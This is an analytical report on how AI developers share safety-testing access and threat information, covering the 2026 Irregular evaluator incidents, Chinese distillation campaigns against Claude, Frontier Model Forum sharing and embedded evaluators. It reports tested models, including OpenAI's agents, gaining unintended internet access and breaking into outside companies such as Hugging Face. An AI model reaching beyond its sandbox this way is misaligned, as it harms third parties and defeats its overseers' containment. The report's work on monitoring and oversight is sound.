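Developers can also be connected through a shared evaluator. Irregular, a start-up, tests the security risks of models for competing developers, often before release. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had gained unintended internet access during Irregular's tests and affected outside organisations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI and Anthropic, that developers deliberately switch off safeguards for such tests.

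Nobody has suggested that Irregular used its access for another purpose. Still, four competitors had given it access, and that access went beyond what they had agreed to. The order in which they found out shows how well they warn each other.

Irregular confirmed on 18 September that all the breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Anthropic seems to have been investigating by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its own review after OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most exact dates come second-hand from Mercer's *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (2026), so they deserve some caution. Meta made its statement after Mann's exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity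 Testing*. Fortune dates the exclusive to Thursday 6 August, but CTV News reports that Meta made its statement on the Wednesday.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | Google's incidents occur | The Business Times |
| 23 July | Anthropic suspends evaluations and starts to review past ones | Mercer |
| 27 July | Anthropic starts to notify the affected organisations | Mercer |
| Late July | Irregular tells the developers | The Business Times |
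| About the end of July | Anthropic tells the public | CTV News |
| 5 or 6 August | Meta confirms its case | CTV News, Fortune |
| By 7 August | OpenAI's case is public too | Semafor |
| About 18 September | Google confirms its cases after a Wall Street Journal report | The Business Times |

*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents from Irregular at the end of July but did not think they required public disclosure. Google did notify the authorities and make sure the three affected organisations knew. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the public learned of a single fault in stages, with Google's incidents coming to light last.

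#### Could one client have warned the others?

By Irregular's account, the private warning worked reasonably well once the fault had been found. Irregular, the only organisation that knew who its clients were, told all the affected developers within a short time. It is unclear whether Anthropic found its cases independently and alerted Irregular, which then checked its work for other clients, or Irregular found the fault first. The dates fit both versions, and none of the accounts resolves the question.

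The bigger delay came earlier, in the two months or so between Google's incidents in May and Google hearing of them. There is no evidence that anyone noticed the incidents in May. If someone had, a warning to the other clients could have led them to pause their tests and might have prevented some of the later incidents.

The records were apparently good enough to find the problem. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing past tests, but only after another developer's disclosure prompted it to look. An ordinary alarm for unexpected internet connections might have caught the problem much sooner, without anyone having to judge a tester's intentions. Because safety tests produce so many alarming prompts, simple checks on where traffic goes may be more useful than sophisticated analysis of its content.

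Without Irregular, one developer could have warned the others only if it knew they used the same evaluator, or if it told everyone. Anthropic's statement was public, so any other client could have read it and checked its own tests. But a public statement is a slow and embarrassing way to pass on a technical warning, and a developer's lawyers may want to delay it.

An evaluator can warn its clients faster, but it has mixed motives when the fault is its own. The Record reports that Irregular declined in August to say whether there had been incidents beyond those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* referred to "a few interactions" with its test environments, and The Record found that the company had not specified a total. Irregular later said that it had already told Google. It may have been keeping a client's confidence, but a developer outside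 the group, or a potential new client, could not learn how far the problem went.

Developers could deal with part of this through contracts that require their evaluators to notify every client within a day or two of finding a fault in shared testing equipment, and to describe the fault without naming the client whose test revealed it. These notices would contain no prompts, model details or results, so they should be much easier to agree on than pooled usage records. Anonymity would be weak if an evaluator had only two or three clients, because each could guess who the others were, but it would probably be enough for a warning that amounts to "check whether your tests could reach the internet between these dates".

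Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Because the developers shared an evaluator, this one change protected all of them. If each had built its own test environment, some might have made the same mistake and had to find and fix it alone.

### Why the cases give no rate of misuse

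These cases began with a disputed contract term, a takeover and a contractor's mistake, not with proof that a safety tester had diverted its access. A register of who controls each recipient, what each supplier has permitted and which evaluators they share would have helped in all of them, while a joint monitor that only looked for stolen answers would have helped little.

These cases don't show how often recipients misuse safety access. Outsiders hear of a dispute when a supplier announces it or a reporter finds out. Meta and Google both confirmed their incidents only after press reports. Nothing enters the public record when a supplier quietly closes an account or tolerates a breach, or when a tester behaves well. Nobody publishes the number of access grants either, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of misuse.

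The lack of any reported misuse in the 2025 exercise is also weak evidence that misuse is rare. The exercise involved only two grants of access, one in each direction, and there is no sign that anybody checked them. Even if a monitor with perfect detection checked 20 grants, it would still find no misuse about one time in 20 if the true rate were 14%. With 100 grants, it would do so at a true rate of about 3%. If the monitor caught only half of all misuse, both rates would double.

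## Evidence from campaigns to copy models through their APIs

AI developers already exchange information about one kind of API misuse, the large-scale copying of their models by outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each look for this in their own usage records and reportedly share some of what they find. This is the closest existing practice to joint monitoring of API use.

Unlike safety testers, the suspected copiers had no permission to use the models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so it could show a breach by tracing an account to a Chinese AI company, without working out what the account was for. A supplier that invites a tester already knows who the tester is, but has to find out what they are using the access for. The harm from copying is also partly commercial, since a copied model can take customers from the original.

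### What Anthropic found

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
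| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a total that someone asking Claude a dozen questions a day would reach in two months. Anthropic's 2025 misuse tests of OpenAI's models produced roughly 26,000 answers, nearly 40 times that average, and DeepSeek's entire campaign was only about six times the size of those tests.

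Anthropic relied on patterns across accounts to detect these campaigns. Its example is a prompt that any customer might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Its description of a typical campaign has three elements: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training a model. A safety benchmark can easily have the first two, and some safety work also has the third. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and Bowman and colleagues also used Claude as a grader in the 2025 exercise. Detectors built to find covert copying would therefore need a lot of adjustment before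 anyone used them to judge invited testers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, so the campaign's match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence of purpose than the switch.

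#### Help from other companies

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, citing IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. It adds that industry partners had sometimes seen the same users behaving the same way on their own services. This suggests that suppliers were comparing observations before the press reported any formal effort.

The partners' corroboration is most useful if they had already identified these users from their own records, without a list of suspects from Anthropic. Anthropic does not name the partners, say which campaigns they helped with or describe the order of events.

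Anthropic made a larger accusation in June 2026, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report from the US think tank SCSP. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, had used almost 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a supplier that reviewed the accounts one at a time could have approved nearly all of them.

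The February report also says that Anthropic strengthened its checks on security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The report gives no figures, and the abuse seems to have come from impostors, not from genuine testers who broke their word. A supplier that grants access for research would need to check identities to catch impostors, but those checks wouldn't stop genuine testers from misusing their access.

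### What OpenAI and Google have published

Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that in early 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had drawn worldwide attention, OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. In a February 2026 memo to the US House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers and of using distillation to build its next chatbot.

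Google wrote in a blog post that it had seen more attempts to extract its models. The Hindustan Times described the post in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* and reported that none of the three companies had yet shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation.

### The sharing reported in April

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The forum's members had signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025. Some of these details are better supported than others.

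| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shares information about distillation through the Forum | OpenAI, on the record |
| Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities | Anthropic, in its February report, which does not mention the Forum |
| Anthropic and Google share through the Forum | Unnamed people; both companies and the Forum declined to comment |
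| Uncertainty about antitrust law limits the sharing | Unnamed people |
| Unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit | One unnamed person, describing an estimate by US officials |

The version of the report that Hindustan Times carried includes no results. It doesn't give the number of accounts the companies closed because of a rival's indicator, how many of those indicators were wrong, or whether the sharing exposed any campaign that one company would have missed. It also doesn't explain what data the companies exchange or whether a customer can contest an indicator. The effort is good evidence that competitors will cooperate against a common threat to their business, but it shows very little about how well such cooperation works.

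In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. ASIS International reports that the administration planned to tell US AI companies about such attempts and help them coordinate. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios suggested the problem might shrink, because a model built on copied answers could fall behind as detection improved.

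### The government's advisory

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made more detailed accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

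The agencies list the American models and the skills that each company allegedly copied. For example, they allege that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But in the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the agencies neither count the requests nor explain how they traced them. Anthropic's February report is more informative on both points.

Some details are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have meant the updates that DeepSeek later issued under both names, but the stated period would still end too early. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so using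 it doesn't require access to OpenAI's servers. These problems suggest that the lists were compiled with less care than such serious accusations call for, but they don't mean that the campaigns never happened.

The agencies include MiniMax's use of Claude Code for its own software development. This use is closer to the conduct Anthropic complained about in 2025 involving OpenAI's engineers, and it is not distillation.

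#### What the agencies recommend

The NSA, CISA and the FBI want American developers to detect suspicious use, alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that offer many models through one API. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the data the agencies suggest sharing, including internet addresses, domains, and the volume and timing of requests. Sharing this data doesn't require a company to hand over prompts or answers, so it resembles an exchange of indicators more than a pooling of usage records.

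Some of the warning signs would also fit a safety tester. One is an account that runs day and night without the pauses a human would take, as an automated tester like the one Anthropic used in 2025 might well do.

The advice to alter answers could cause more trouble for safety research. A provider could secretly make the copied data less useful by giving a suspected copier less detailed reasoning, varying the style of the answers or switching the copier to a weaker model. It could also add controlled noise to the outputs, though this can make the model less accurate for everyone who receives them.

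If a provider did this to an honest evaluator by mistake, the evaluator would be testing the wrong model. It might report that the model could not help with a cyberattack when the version on sale could. Help Net Security notes that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about model changes, but a provider can do that only if it knows who they are. A university group that tests models through an ordinary paid account might never hear of the change, so evaluators have a strong reason to register their accounts with providers.

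Secret penalties would also make appeals almost useless. A recipient whose account is closed knows it and can complain, but one that gets worse answers may blame the model. If several suppliers act on the same mistaken indicator, the recipient can't find the problem by comparing suppliers either. Suppliers that share indicators about known recipients should therefore agree not to alter answers in secret. There is less reason to object to secretly altering answers for anonymous accounts that have already broken the rules.

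### China's reply and the dispute over motives

China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as common practice among AI companies, including American ones, and accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also called the technique neutral, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The Chinese embassy in Washington had called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

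DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. Several leading Chinese developers reject the broader claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

Officials on both sides seem to have been a little more flexible in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes a July 2026 meeting in Chengdu between the US Commerce Department and Chinese regulators. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation but was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though it promised nothing specific. Chinese developers have also asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data, and a clear answer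 would help American developers too.

#### Is this about safety or market share?

Anthropic presents distillation as a safety problem. American developers train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Someone who copies a model's skills may not copy its refusals, so the dangerous abilities could spread without the protections. A government could then use the copy for hacking or surveillance, and if the copy's developer published its weights, anyone could run it.

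Parts of this argument are sound, since copying can give a developer capabilities sooner than it could have built them itself, and published weights can't be recalled. But the copier decides what safeguards to add, as it would for any other model it trained. A capable model built from scratch and released without safeguards would be just as dangerous. Anthropic's February report includes no test of whether copying from Claude made the accused companies' models less safe.

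Anthropic's critics think it is defending its market. Most models from Chinese developers are free to download and cheaper to use, while American developers need paying customers to help cover hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which would slow the same competitors. It says Chinese progress does not show that export controls have failed, because much of that progress came from copying American models.

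The campaigns sought coding and tool use skills. Anthropic sells these skills, but a hacker would also want them, so the choice of skills doesn't settle the argument.

Developers' treatment of a domestic copier is more revealing. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. OpenAI cited this when it threatened to cut off Cursor, then reached a new agreement with Musk's company in December. If safety had been the only concern, the discussion would probably have centred on xAI's safeguards. The government has a better reason to treat foreign and domestic copiers differently, because its security agencies are supposed to worry about foreign military use.

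The charge of double standards against American AI developers is stronger on copyright than on their use of Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models published them for others to use, and downloading one doesn't require a fraudulent account. On copyright, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over training data. Fortune (2026) raised the same issue when Anthropic made its first accusations. Like the AI companies, the people suing complain that somebody took their work without permission to build a competing product.

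The accusers' commercial motive affects who will trust a joint scheme, particularly if a small developer has to accept the judgment of larger ones, though it doesn't make the accusations false. Members of a consortium could label each indicator with the rule it concerns, such as a ban on false identities, on training with the outputs or on seeking dangerous information. Outsiders could then see whether the scheme was used mostly for safety or for protecting sales.

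### How much can outsiders check?

Only Anthropic has the logs behind its counts. SCSP, which takes the threat from Chinese distillation seriously, still labels the figures "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". The counts may also include some legitimate requests, because resellers ran some of the accounts and also served unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say whether it excluded those customers' requests.

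The September advisory adds the authority of three agencies but may not add much new evidence. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on their own intelligence and how much on records from the companies that had already made the accusations. If they relied mainly on the companies' records, counting the advisory as separate confirmation would be the same mistake as counting a copied flag twice.

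The best outside check so far is a Reuters review, reported in The Straits Times, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that Chinese researchers had openly described how they trained local models on American ones. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

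These documents establish that at least one of the accused companies has engaged in the practice. They don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or the millions of exchanges with Claude, and they don't fully support the idea that the Chinese state is directing the campaigns. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but they don't instruct companies to copy American models.

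The Shanghai project also matters for safety access because it shows how few answers a copier may need. It used 5,000, less than a fifth of the number Anthropic received in its misuse tests of OpenAI's models. The researchers picked answers that suited their purpose, and transcripts of a model refusing to discuss bombs would be less useful to most competitors. Still, a tester who mixed 5,000 useful questions into a large evaluation could collect a worthwhile training set, and the extra volume would be barely noticeable.

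Measuring what the copying achieved is even harder. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. As SCSP acknowledges, comparing the models' scores over time can't resolve this, because a rising score doesn't show what caused it.

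Anthropic described improvements to its defences against copying in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap between Chinese and Western models might grow to about nine months, from three to six. The United States had also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, so it is hard to tell how much of any growth would be due to the stronger defences.

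Anthropic could make its claims easier to check without publishing its detection methods. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine a random sample of the flagged accounts, estimate how many Anthropic had attributed correctly, and ask Anthropic's partners when each of them first noticed the same actors. But to confirm that a particular model was trained on Claude's answers, the auditor would need the accused company's training records, and that company has no agreement with Anthropic requiring it to share them. A supplier of safety access can ask for the right to inspect such records before it provides an account.

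## What existing industry and government bodies collect and share

Several existing or planned bodies pass safety information between AI developers, or from developers to outside assessors and governments. Going by what they have published, none tracks how a developer uses access granted by a rival. Some could do part of this tracking, because they already bring competitors together under agreed rules or have people working inside the companies.

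| Body | Who takes part | What goes in | Who receives it | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, signed March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | The other companies | No penalties made public |
| AI-ISAC, still in planning in February 2026 | Undecided | Warnings about AI security | Companies, infrastructure operators, agencies | Undecided |
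| AI and cybersecurity coordination group, announced July 2026 | Unnamed AI developers and providers of essential services | Software flaws that AI systems find | The other participants | No powers announced |
| Embedded evaluators, from mid-2026 | A developer and the evaluators it admits | Internal models, records and interviews | The evaluator, then the developer and partly the public | Publication, within limits |
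| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Probably incident reports and test results | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Each company's own safety controls | The company's auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information about advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies in the pilot and sets out the terms. Anything they share has to fall into one of three categories:

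- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a model and ways to exploit them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including technical indicators and information about who might be responsible
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to act without human direction

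Copying a model through fake accounts fits the threats category reasonably well because the copiers have no permission to use the model. An invited tester who keeps the model's answers to train another model is harder to classify, because the supplier authorised the access and the tester may not have manipulated the model or found any weakness in it. To warn the other developers, the supplier would have to interpret "threat" more broadly. The tester might also be one of the six developers, and would then receive the warning about itself.

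The agreement also has a kind of end-use rule, which allows members only nine uses of the information they receive. These include threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and finding security gaps in a company's own systems. Most of the nine are limited to safety and security.

A member that receives a collection of jailbreaks from another member is allowed to test its own model with them and to generate training data from them to close a known safety gap. Presumably it is not allowed to use them in a sales pitch to show that the sender's model is easier to break, or to study them for hints about how the sender trains its models. The sender can't tell how the recipient has used them, just as a supplier of model access can't track how its model's answers are used. The Forum's brief mentions legal and technical safeguards for intellectual property and antitrust compliance, but it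 doesn't describe any check on recipients or any penalty for breaking the rule.

The permitted uses include improving systems that detect unauthorised access or potential misuse, so a member can already feed a rival's indicator into its own monitoring. To extend the agreement to shared safety access, the members would mainly need to add a fourth category of information, covering breaches of the terms on which one developer tests another's model. They would also have to decide whether stopping a competitor from copying a coding skill counts as a safety purpose, which critics also dispute with Anthropic over distillation.

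#### What the Forum reports after a year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions in fields like biology whose answers could help either a researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum credited the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements across member companies.

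This is the Forum's assessment of its own programme, and it includes no figures. Outsiders can't tell how many items the companies exchanged, whether all six contributed, or which improvement followed from which warning. It would be useful to know whether one or two companies supplied most of the material. The Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, and a company that gives much more than it receives has some reason to fear one.

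The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and to explore exchanges with governments. It also wants to host and distribute safety tools, including some too sensitive to publish, which would make it a supplier of shared access. If members ran the tools on the Forum's servers, the Forum would hold usage records for all of them, and no member would need to see another member's records. This would be a modest and fairly realistic first trial of joint monitoring.

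The May brief also separates three activities that people tend to confuse. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction, incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, and incident response is containing the damage. The Forum advises against any design in which sharing triggers a duty to report. Developers would tell their rivals less about near misses if doing so meant they had to file a report with a regulator. Similarly, a supplier with early, doubtful signs that a tester was misusing its access might discuss them with other suppliers in confidence, but not if doing so started a formal case.

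### Government channels

The US government has planned or set up separate channels for AI security, mostly to protect the organisations that use software.

Operators in a sector such as water or finance exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. In early February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said a draft memo was still going through the government and officials were still considering several options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said he knew of no launch date.

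The plan describes a centre for the sectors that use AI, but Cybersecurity Dive expects AI companies to share information there too, and to brief the government on what they find. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group" later, but the Forum's agreement was already almost a year old. Unless the two bodies divide the work clearly, a developer with evidence about a suspicious account might have to choose between them or report it twice.

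The coordination group announced in July 2026 has a narrower purpose. AI models have become good at finding software flaws, and the group lets AI developers share those flaws with the hospitals, banks and energy companies that run the software. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the group in June and assigned it to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, said that developers of open-source models would take part but didn't specify which developers were involved.

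Neither channel is well suited to reporting a competitor's misuse of a safety test, because most members would have no part in the dispute and no way to judge it. Reports to the coordination group could still reveal some commercial information, since a developer that reports many serious flaws also shows its competitors roughly how good its model is at finding them.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five developers to test their models. Developers give the information to the government, so no rival runs the tests or sees the raw results. CAISI has an advantage as a possible monitor because it deals with several competitors and sells no model of its own, but it could lack capacity. People in the industry doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch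 AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Reading usage records from several companies would add to its workload.

#### Promises and plans abroad

In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" and agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

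Australia intends to go further. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". It has not yet published a draft law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't address limits on how the government could use what companies disclose in incident reports. The Forum's agreement, by contrast, has a written list of permitted uses. A supplier might hesitate to tell a regulator that a tester had misused its model if the regulator could use the report to penalise the supplier for weak security.

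### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators come closest to seeing end use, because they work inside the company that would receive any diverted answers. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the companies. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The argument also applies to copied answers, because a developer may have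 used them months before its model goes on sale, and the finished model may show few traces of them.

By October, six METR researchers had laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks.

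OpenAI started with a smaller trial. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, before either company's public pledge. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the two on site and that their devices never left the premises. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it called its first phase of embedded assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months.

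| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| What the public gets | METR's own assessments | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
| What the company can ask to remove | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
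| Can the evaluator disclose the removals? | Yes | Not independently | Yes, and it can explain how they affect its conclusions |

In all three arrangements, the evaluator reports to the developer and to the public. The published terms do not mention reporting to a rival whose model the developer has been testing.

#### Who pays, and who owns the evaluator

Anthropic was creating three tiers of evaluators. On the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator on the highest tier.

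It's unclear how this affects the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported earlier in October that Anthropic had named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The objection would be even stronger if Accenture were checking how Anthropic used a competitor's model, because the competitor would have to trust the findings of Anthropic's business partner.

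METR avoids part of this problem. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models). This free use is itself shared access, so METR is a recipient as well as an inspector. It also gives the companies some leverage over METR, though METR is less exposed than it would be if it depended on a single company.

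An evaluator's ownership could change too. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If a developer bought an evaluator that also worked for its competitors, those competitors would face the same question OpenAI faced when SpaceX bought Cursor, except that the evaluator might have seen their unreleased models. Contracts with shared evaluators should specify what happens to the access and the stored records after a sale.

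#### One evaluator for several rivals

METR already works for several competing developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic had not obtained unedited reasoning from OpenAI in the 2025 exercise.

METR also reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement could be useful in joint monitoring, because a monitor that had to keep a recipient's records secret could still tell the supplier whether those records would have changed its verdict.

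According to CNA, the companies worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take proprietary information to its rivals. OpenAI's escorts and on-site devices make it harder to carry off files, but they do little about what a researcher remembers. By late November, METR had six people at Anthropic and plans for two assessments at OpenAI, one of which would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Keeping separate teams for the two companies would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would also remove some of the benefit of sharing evaluators, since nobody at METR could then compare what one company sent with what the other kept.

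Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If each of six developers tested the other five, there would be 30 grants of access to track, all giving competitors access to unreleased models. A single common evaluator would need only six grants, none of them to a competitor. Developers may still know better than an outsider where to look for faults, as the 2025 exercise suggested, so a smaller number of mutual tests could be worthwhile.

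#### Could they find diverted answers?

Apollo's agreement gives it relevant training data, and METR is to examine records of what OpenAI's model did during training. An evaluator with this access might notice answers from a rival's model in the data, for instance because the text names that model. But nobody has asked these evaluators to look for such answers. Apollo's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, which it can do properly without checking where training examples came from.

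Adding the question to a contract would take one sentence, but the rules on disclosure would be harder to settle. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that answers from a safety test of Claude had gone into a training run. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that it had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, but Anthropic would not learn what the engineer had said. The rule protects employees and guards against gossip, but it also blocks one of the most likely ways for misuse to become known.

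METR's terms at Anthropic look better suited to the purpose. Anthropic can't block publication, and misuse of a rival's answers doesn't clearly fall into any of the categories that UA.News mentions. METR would probably still need a private way to inform the supplier, who would want to act before the misuse became public.

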